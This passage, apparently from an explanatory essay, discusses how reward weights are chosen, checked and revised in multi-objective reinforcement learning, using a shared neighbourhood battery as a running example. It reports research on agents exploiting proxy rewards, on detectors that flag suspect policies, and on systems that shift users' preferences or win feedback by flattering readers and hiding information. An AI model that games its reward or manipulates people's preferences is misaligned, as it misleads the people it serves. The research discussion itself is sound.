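The battery doesn't meet the second condition, because no score can fall below zero. Measured with the true weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, leaving out equity lowers the chosen option's score by 0.12. Leaving out autonomy or sustainability doesn't lower it, because A is still chosen. Omitting a principle is harmful only if the system can increase its reward by sacrificing that principle.

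Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. One is to stop the robot from changing anything its reward doesn't mention, which is difficult when nobody has a complete list of those things. The other is to update the reward regularly so that it covers the attributes that currently matter most. They prove that these updates improve the outcome at each step if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

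### Ethical values set by hand

Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, tested how much an agent's behaviour depends on numbers that a programmer picks. Their simulated drones had three tasks: flying over the areas that most needed aid after a disaster, crossing a game reserve without scaring animals and carrying a defibrillator to a patient. For each task, a programmer tried five sets of rewards, adjusting them after seeing the results. In the game reserve, for example, the penalty for scaring animals was 10 or 50, and the reward for arriving was 10, 50 or 100. The researchers compared these with a reward based on published models, such as a formula for how a patient's chance of survival falls with delay. They tested each reward on five maps.

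The results from the hand-set rewards varied widely, especially in the disaster task. There, the modelled reward beat the hand-set average for total damage relieved on four of the five maps, but the best hand-set reward sometimes beat the modelled one. In the game reserve, the modelled reward led to no disturbance on any map, while the hand-set rewards led to significantly more. In the defibrillator task, the modelled reward matched the best hand-set one but did not beat it.

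The comparison somewhat favours the models, because a designer would deploy the best of five attempts, not the average. Rigley and colleagues also scored the disaster flights with the same damage formulas they had used to build the modelled reward. They acknowledge that only one programmer set the numbers.

The gap also reflects more than weight errors. In the disaster task, the hand-set reward treated areas with high economic output and large populations as the neediest, but in the published formulas, predicted deaths fall as economic output rises, while predicted costs increase. In the game reserve, the two rewards disagreed about where a drone would do the most harm. Both are differences in what the terms measure, and a better penalty wouldn't remove them. The modelled rewards also contain choices made by hand, including giving 50 points for arriving and treating deaths, people affected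 and financial damage as equally important.

A recent driving proposal shows how little justification such constants can receive. Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, train a system to choose between staying on course, swerving left and swerving right when a collision is unavoidable. Its default reward is

0.3 × safety reward + 0.7 × reward learned from human judgements

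They explain that a weight of 0.7 makes human preferences the dominant signal but report no tests of other values. They limit the learned reward to between −3 and 3 before weighting it, so it can add or subtract at most 2.1. They don't give the range of the safety reward, so a reader can't tell whether human preferences dominate. They do justify the optional penalty of 100 for swerving into a pedestrian by noting that it exceeds any reward the system could earn.

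The system chose the action with the fewest casualties in 42.5% of test cases when human judgements were included, compared with a peak of 90.3% without them. The first figure comes from the end of training, so the comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, but there were only two raters.

The experiment can't show whether the weight was wrong or the term itself was. The human judgements may have been a poor measure of casualties at any weight, or they may have been useful at 0.2 and harmful at 0.7. Training with several weights in between would have helped distinguish these explanations.

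### Checks a designer can make

The most direct check is a weight sweep, in which the designers train with several sets of weights and compare the results. With sustainability at 0.2, the battery gets policy B at an equity weight of 0.3 and policy A at 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. If the designers have the separate scores for A and B, they can calculate the switching point without further training. They can then tell the residents that the battery would still get policy A if the equity weight were cut from 0.5 to 0.38, which is more useful than defending 0.5 as exact.

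A sweep over the weights can't show that a reward term is missing or measures the wrong thing, because every run uses the same terms. If the results barely change, the policy may be robust, or the weights may have little effect on training, as *GDPO* found with easy objectives. Results from a small model may also be wrong for a larger one.

Designers can also report each term's score alongside the total. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the total rose while correctness collapsed. Separate scores reveal such losses, but only as accurately as the terms measure them. The street-based equity score for policy B would be 0.8 even though two homes had no power, and a missing term would not appear in the report at all. Checking that the proxy and the true goal are correlated isn't enough either, because Pan and colleagues found strong positive correlations between the two in most of the cases where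 agents exploited the proxy.

Another option is to compare a new policy with an older one that people trust. Pan and colleagues built detectors that flag policies whose actions differ too much from the trusted policy's. On at least one task, every detector they report in detail ranked a problematic policy as more suspect than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, when guessing would achieve 50%. The method can also flag a policy that differs because it is better.

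The most informative way to check the weights is to work out which trade-offs they imply. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared the scores that published rewards would give a car that drives halfway and then crashes with the scores they would give a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they could evaluate gave the higher score to the crash. One of the nine came from a racing game, where crashes matter less.

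They also calculated how much risk each reward accepts. Suppose a successful 10-kilometre trip is worth 10 points, staying parked is worth 0 and crashing halfway is worth −90. If p is the chance of success, driving and staying parked are equally good when

10p − 90(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 0.9. The reward therefore favours driving even if the car crashes on almost one trip in ten. To demand fewer than one crash per million kilometres, the penalty would have to be about a million points. None of the nine published rewards required a car to drive as safely as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old, by Knox and colleagues' rough estimate. The strictest would have accepted about 2,000 times as many crashes.

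One argument for small penalties is that a large one may teach an unskilled car never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the car improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted their rewards by trial and error, which can fit the rewards to one algorithm and one test environment.

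For the battery, weights of 0.5 on equity and 0.3 on autonomy imply that autonomy would have to rise by 0.83 to make up for a fall in equity from 0.9 to 0.4. Policy A already scores 0.4 on autonomy and the scale stops at 1, so autonomy alone could not make up for the fall. Residents can say whether they agree with that trade-off without knowing anything about reinforcement learning.

Residents' answers are only as good as the description of the outcomes. If the designers describe equity as a comparison between streets, residents may approve a trade they would reject if they knew about the two homes. Someone also has to think of the right cases to ask about. Abouelazm, Michel and Zoellner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, consider it impractical to check by hand whether a driving reward encourages undesired behaviour, and call for automatic methods.

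Knox and colleagues have separate checks for missing and overlapping terms. Designers can list the outcomes people care about, then look for any that the reward omits or counts twice. If one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, damage to the car counts in both, so its effective weight is higher than either term's weight alone. If the people who wrote the reward also write the list, they will tend to leave out whatever they overlooked the first time, which is a reason to have the residents write it.

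## What happens when preferences change after the weights are fixed?

Weights that match people's preferences at training can stop matching them later. The neighbourhood's battery could last fifteen years, and in the last year a controller with fixed weights would still make the trade-offs that residents wanted in the first year. The right response depends on what has changed, and especially on whether the controller helped cause the change.

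### Four sources of change

Residents who once put equity first may decide, after a few winters, that they care more about running their heating when they like.

Average preferences can also shift because the population changes, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose eight adults live in the four homes. Six belong to the equity group, with weights of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and two belong to the autonomy group, with weights of (0.2, 0.6, 0.2). Their average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which matches the designers' weights. Then five of the equity group move out, and four people from the autonomy group and one from the sustainability group move in. The average is now (0.25, 0.5, 0.25). In Korecki and colleagues' traffic simulation, each driver had a fixed preference, so the weights changed only as different cars approached the junction.

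Sometimes circumstances change what people's values require, even though the values stay the same. If a resident starts dialysis at home, equity may require more power for that home, but a term based on the Gini index would count the extra power as inequality. The designers would have to repair the term, and they wouldn't learn this from a new survey of weights. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* treats norms similarly, in that a reason can suspend a norm in one context and a further reason can restore it.

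Finally, the system itself can change what people want. Korecki and colleagues suggest that the drivers who asked for fewer stops, and got stuck at lights that never change, would start asking for shorter waits. They would have learned what their first preference led to, so the change would not seem manipulative. Other cases are harder to judge, such as a video service that gradually shifts its users' tastes toward whatever it recommends.

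### How quickly preferences move

*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews research on how preferences change over periods ranging from moments to generations. Hunger and other bodily states can change how people judge risks and delays from one moment to the next. As people age, they tend to give more weight to close relationships and emotional stability. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart argued that conditions early in life shape people's core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones, even if individuals keep the same values.

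The review gives no rates, but opinion polls offer a rough idea. Gallup found that support among Americans for legal same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 70% in 2021, or about 1.7 percentage points a year. At that pace, opinion would move by about 26 points over the battery's fifteen years. This is one of the faster shifts on record, and it concerns a yes-or-no question, not how much of one principle people would give up for another. Evidence on how quickly such trade-offs change seems scarce.

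Short-term changes matter too, because designers who survey residents can mistake them for lasting ones. Residents who answer on a freezing January night may weight autonomy more heavily than they would in May. Kanwal and Tran separate passing wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values, and a survey of weights could pick up any of these. The designers should at least repeat the survey in the same season and with the same wording. Otherwise, they could mistake the effect of the season or the wording for a change in what residents value.

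### What outdated weights cost

Suppose the designers trained the controller on weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the residents now hold weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25.

| Policy | Value at the old weights | Value at the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.67 | 0.55 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| D | 0.58 | 0.575 |

The controller still runs A, which is now worth 0.55 to the residents. B would be worth 0.65, so the regret is 0.10. Even D would now suit them slightly better than A.

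The controller's own records don't show this loss, because the controller behaves exactly as it did before and still scores 0.67 at the old weights. Reporting the three principles separately doesn't help either, because those scores are still 0.9, 0.4 and 0.5. If an engineer switched the battery to B, the old weighted score would fall from 0.67 to 0.55 and set off an alarm, even though the residents would be better off by their own standards. Only information from outside the reward can show that the weights are outdated, such as a new survey, a rise in complaints or residents switching the controller off.

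A gradual change causes no loss at first. If the residents' weights move steadily from old to new over ten years, A remains the best policy for almost five and a half years. B is better after that, and the regret from keeping A grows to 0.10 by the tenth year. If the designers never revise the reward weights, the total loss over fifteen years is about 0.73, roughly equal to seven years at the full regret.

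### Controllers that keep learning

One remedy is to let the system keep learning after people start using it. Chaput and colleagues designed their energy controllers to do this, and two of their tests changed the reward partway through. For the first 2,000 steps of one test, the controllers were rewarded only for limiting over-consumption. After that, the reward was the average of over-consumption and equity. The second test also added comfort to the average after 6,000 steps. Nobody told the controllers about the changes, so they had to learn them from their rewards.

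Many learning algorithms gradually make smaller updates and try fewer new actions, which helps them settle on one policy, but QSOM doesn't do this. It sorts the controller's readings into 144 typical situations and its possible actions into 9 typical ones, then keeps an estimate of how good each action is in each situation. In the version Chaput and colleagues used, every new result moves the relevant estimate 60% of the way towards what the controller just experienced, so after three updates only about 6% of the old estimate is left. QDSOM, a variant, uses maps that are meant to rearrange themselves when the readings suddenly change.

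Chaput and colleagues compared these algorithms with DDPG, a standard deep-learning method for continuous actions, and with its multi-agent version. Across two sizes of neighbourhood and two kinds of demand data, QSOM averaged 0.82 to 0.90 in the test with one change and 0.83 to 0.89 in the test with two. DDPG averaged 0.74 to 0.81 with one change and 0.71 to 0.82 with two. QDSOM usually scored between them, and the multi-agent version of DDPG never scored above 0.72.

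These scores are averages over the whole run, including the period before the change, so a method could score badly without being slow to adapt. The multi-agent version did poorly even when the reward never changed. The comparison between QSOM and DDPG is more informative in the smaller neighbourhood with averaged daily demand, because the two started almost level there.

| Reward | QSOM | DDPG |
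|---|---|---|
| Over-consumption only | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Equity only | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Fixed sum of over-consumption and comfort | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| One change | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Two changes | 0.89 | 0.82 |

DDPG learned the over-consumption and equity rewards separately about as well as QSOM, but it fell 0.11 behind when the reward switched from one of them to the average of both. Some of that gap may come from combining goals, since DDPG was also 0.04 behind when the reward was a fixed sum of the two. The rest is reasonable evidence that QSOM adapts better to a change in reward.

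However, the first change was easy. A neighbourhood where every building is equally cold can score well on both over-consumption and equity, so the controllers may have barely needed to change their behaviour. Adding comfort was a harder test because comfort conflicts with saving power. But none of the tests reversed an earlier priority, whereas the battery's residents do when they move from equity to autonomy. Chaput and colleagues also acknowledge that they tried their algorithms in only one environment.

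Even when constant learning works, a controller that keeps experimenting will sometimes try poor actions on real households. Someone must also notice when people's values have changed and rewrite the reward, because the controller adapts to the reward and not directly to the residents.

### Controllers that are told the new weights

Adapting is easier if the system receives the new weights as an input. The best-known early experiments with neural networks are in *Dynamic Weights in Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Abels, Roijers and colleagues, 2018). The agent drives a cart that collects two kinds of ore from five mines and sells them at a base. The weights are the current prices of the ores and of fuel, and each of seven policies is best for some range of prices.

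In one test, the researchers set the weights to new random values every 50,000 steps. In the other, they moved the weights steadily towards a random target over ten episodes, then towards another. In both, they measured regret against the best policy for the current weights.

They compared three main approaches. The simplest retrains one network for the current weights. Another stores trained policies in a library and, when the weights change, resumes training from the stored policy that looks best for the new ones. Their own method trains a single network that takes the weights as an input. It trains on each experience twice, once with the current weights and once with weights from earlier in training, so that it doesn't forget old trade-offs. The table gives average regret over the last 250,000 steps, with every agent also keeping a varied selection of old episodes in memory.

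| Approach | Rare, sudden changes | Constant, gradual changes |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain for the current weights | 0.207 | 0.319 |
| Library of stored policies | 0.063 | 0.709 |
| One network that takes the weights as an input | 0.068 | 0.064 |

The library did as well as the single network when it had time to train each policy. When the weights kept changing, its policies never finished training, and it kept choosing old ones whose value it had overestimated. The retrained network settled on one policy and used it for every set of weights. The library's poor results under constant change are not evidence against a library that designers complete in advance, which is realistic for the battery because it needs only three policies.

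When changes were rare, the varied memory lowered the single network's regret over the last 250,000 steps to 0.068, compared with 0.184 without it. Without that memory, recent episodes gave the network little information about behaviour that other weights would favour. A designer who expects preferences to change therefore has a reason to keep old training data, including data from policies that nobody currently wants.

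In these experiments, the agents always knew the current weights. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that earlier research on changing weights in groups of agents generally assumes this, or assumes that someone designed the changes. Assuming that agents know the weights is reasonable for market prices, which are public, but there is no published figure for the weight residents currently give to equity.

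A more recent method has the system generate its own weights. In *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned component uses each agent's local information to produce new weights for that agent at every step, and those weights determine how training credits the agent's actions. The paper calls these weights preferences, but they don't come from people. The technique may help agents cooperate, but it doesn't adjust the weights to reflect changes in residents' views.

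### When the system changes what people want

So far, the change in preferences has come from outside the controller. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study what happens when a system's own actions can cause it. They extend the Markov decision process by including the person's state of mind, θ (theta), which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. The system's action affects both the next state of the world and the next θ, and each θ has its own reward function. A policy's total score is then

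the sum over all steps of R_θ(what happened at that step)

and the designers have to decide which θ to use. They could use the one the person had at the start, the one they have at each step, or the one they have at the end. If one policy is best under every possible θ, the choice makes no difference. Otherwise, Carroll and colleagues call the problem normatively ambiguous, because the model can't determine which policy is right.

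The battery example shows why the choice matters. Suppose that after a year under B, the residents get so used to controlling their own power that their average weights become 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, while under A their weights stay at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. B is worth 0.55 at the original weights and 0.80 at the new ones. The table adds up each policy's value over ten years.

| Weights used to judge each year | A every year | B every year |
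|---|---|---|
| Those held at the start | 6.70 | 5.50 |
| Those held during that year | 6.70 | 7.75 |
| Those held at the end | 6.70 | 8.00 |

Judging each year by the weights people hold at the time rewards the controller for changing those weights, even though the method seems respectful. B loses 0.12 in the first year compared with A, then gains 0.13 in every later year, so its total is higher after two years. The controller doesn't need to intend this or have a concept of preferences, because training favours the policy with the higher total. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for a model with two possible states of mind. If the average reward after an irreversible change is higher than the best average possible without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. They think that recommender systems rewarded for clicks come close to being scored by the preferences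 users hold at the time.

Using the final weights is even more permissive. B would win over a period of just one year if the residents' weights had changed by then, because their original objections would no longer count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to the usual way of training language models on human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. A model can then score well by flattering the reader or hiding information.

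A controller with fixed weights keeps using the original ones by default, so it gains nothing by winning people over to different preferences. But it also ignores changes of mind that people made for good reasons. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a man called Bob can become a conspiracy theorist. If he already is one when the system learns his preferences, the best policy according to those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he ever loses interest. Regular retraining may not solve this, because Bob may sincerely ask for more conspiracy theories each time.

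Fixed preferences can also lead a system to change people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that follows his initial preferences encourages him to become one. He then finds he hates the life, but the assistant keeps encouraging him because his earlier self would have approved.

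Planning over a shorter period can prevent slow manipulation, but it isn't reliable. A system that plans only one step ahead may still choose clickbait, because the loss of trust comes later. Another option is to use the preferences people would have had without the system. That requires knowledge nobody has, and it rules out beneficial influence, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

The most cautious of the eight options that Carroll and colleagues compare allows a policy only if, in every state of mind the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as the system doing nothing. The result depends heavily on what counts as doing nothing. If it means running a simple timer that scores 0.4 on every principle, all four battery policies pass and the residents still have to choose among them. If it means leaving A in place, the rule protects whichever policy was installed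 first. B fails because A scores higher under the original weights, and C and D fail too.

These examples are deliberately simple, and a harmless change in preferences can look harmful because the same numbers fit both. The residents in the table may have been won over by a convenience that leaves two homes without power, or they may have discovered that they enjoy running their own lives. Carroll and colleagues make this point about their own examples, and argue that the mathematics alone may be unable to identify the right objective.

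### Constructive Alignment

Kanwal and Tran think it is hopeless to try to avoid influencing people. They point to a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, in which changing the mix of posts people saw slightly altered the emotions they expressed. Their proposal, Constructive Alignment, lets a system pursue its best estimate of people's well-being within limits on how it may change them. They suggest five:

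- The system should not increase conflict between people's immediate wants and their deeper commitments.
- People should still endorse what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not move their preferences too far from where they would otherwise have been.
- It should not make their factual beliefs less accurate.
- When it is unsure what they want, it should keep their options open.

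The limit on moving preferences is the most concrete. At each step, the designers compare people's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline, such as no system or a human tutor. The gap must stay below a cap, and the sum of the gaps over time must stay within a separate limit. For the battery, the gap could be the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of weights. Moving from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) would give a gap of 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.0.

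Oddly, under this formula a small but permanent change of mind can use more of the budget than a drastic temporary one. A gap of 0.1 that lasts fifteen years uses 1.5, while a gap of 1.0 that disappears after one year uses only 1.0. The cap, as written, limits the size of the gap at any moment, however slowly the gap opened, although Kanwal and Tran describe it as a way to control the speed of change.

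Asking whether people endorse the result also has the same problem as relying on their final preferences, since residents who have come to love B will say they endorse it. The other limits are meant to catch this. For example, a controller that misled residents about who was losing power would violate the limit on false beliefs. The five limits together are more convincing than any one of them, but they could conflict, and Kanwal and Tran don't rank them.

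Kanwal and Tran's framework leaves the distance measure, the baseline and all the tolerances open, and they haven't tested it in an experiment. If the designers used it, they would replace three disputed weights with a longer list of disputed numbers. Its main advance over Carroll and colleagues is to say which kinds of influence are objectionable, instead of treating every influence as suspect. Kanwal and Tran also suggest that the requirements should grow with a system's influence. A battery controller has much less influence over its users than a chatbot they confide in, so it probably needs only the simplest checks.

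### Rules for revising the weights

For a system like the battery, the most practical approach is to survey the residents regularly and keep B and C ready in case they want to switch. How often to survey, and how readily to act on the results, depends on how much is lost by switching late. The table uses the earlier example, in which the weights change steadily for ten years and then stay constant.

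| Rule | Battery switches to B | Value lost over fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Never revise the weights | Never | 0.73 |
| Survey every five years | Year 10 | 0.23 |
| Survey every two years | Year 6 | 0.003 |
| Survey yearly, switch if B leads by 0.05 twice in a row | Year 9 | 0.14 |

The five-year schedule does badly because its first survey comes just before the switching point, when A still leads by 0.01. Designers who looked only at which policy won would leave the battery alone until year 10. If they also looked at the lead, they would see that it had fallen from 0.12, and they could repeat the survey the following year.

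Waiting for B to lead clearly in two surveys has a larger downside in this example, but it protects against false alarms. People's answers vary between surveys even when their views haven't changed, and near the switching point that variation could flip the battery back and forth between A and B, repeatedly cutting and restoring power to two homes.

An expiry date forces people to decide whether to keep the weights, which lapse unless someone renews them. The designers then have to decide what the controller does if they lapse. Equal weights select policy A, so using them as the fallback, though it looks neutral, would let residents who like A get it by blocking every renewal. If the old weights stay in force instead, the expiry date is only a reminder to review them, though that may be enough for a busy neighbourhood.

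None of these rules helps if the residents start to care about something that has no reward term. Korecki and colleagues' voting system has an advantage here because designers can add a network for a new objective without retraining the others. However, they tested it with only two objectives.

### Reasons to leave the weights alone

A weight that can be changed is also exposed to pressure, fashion and manipulation. An energy company that earns more when households use more power could campaign for a higher weight on autonomy. Residents who learn how the averaging works could exaggerate their views in every survey instead of only once.

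Adjusting to a temporary change in preferences can also be worse than ignoring it. Suppose the residents hold the new weights for one year and then return to the old ones. A battery that switches to B at the start of that year gains 0.10. If the next survey is two years after the last one, the battery loses 0.12 in the second year, because A would again have been better. The net loss over the two years is 0.02.

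People sometimes want their earlier preferences to win. Carroll and colleagues describe a woman who, for health reasons, asks an assistant to refuse all her future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that request and order a burger. The assistant can't respect both requests, and the later one isn't obviously more authentic. The residents who share the battery could likewise adopt a high weight on equity in summer because they expect to be selfish in January. Some may also have relied on that weight, for example by replacing a gas boiler with electric heating.

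The residents with most to lose are those in the two homes that get nothing under B. If a survey is used to average everyone's weights, they could end up with B after five of their neighbours moved away. This is a good reason to make some decisions harder to change than others. The residents could revise the weights every two years, but keep a separate minimum for each home that they can lower only if the homes it protects agree. Many countries similarly make constitutional rights harder to change than ordinary laws.

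### Who may revise them

None of these researchers fully explains who should have the authority to change the weights. Korecki and colleagues come closest by giving it to whoever is using the junction at the time. They assume that the public trusts the voting rule, and suggest that people should also choose the available objectives democratically. Their arrangement suits drivers, who bear most of the consequences within minutes. A vote about the battery's sustainability also affects people who don't live there yet, so someone needs to represent them.

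Who decides should depend on what caused the change. If residents have revised their views or new people have moved in, the current residents have the strongest claim to set the weights, within whatever minimum protects each home. Engineers can tell them which policy the new weights would select and how narrowly it would beat the alternatives. If circumstances have changed what equity requires, as with the dialysis machine, a revised weight wouldn't solve the problem, so engineers should propose a new term for the residents to approve.

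If the controller may have shaped the residents' preferences, neither the controller nor the company that profits from it should decide whether the change counts. An outside reviewer could compare the residents with people on a similar street that has no shared battery. If preferences on both streets had shifted towards autonomy by the same amount, the controller would probably not be the cause. If they had shifted only on the street with the battery, the reviewer could run a different policy for a few months and survey the residents again before anyone made the new weights permanent.
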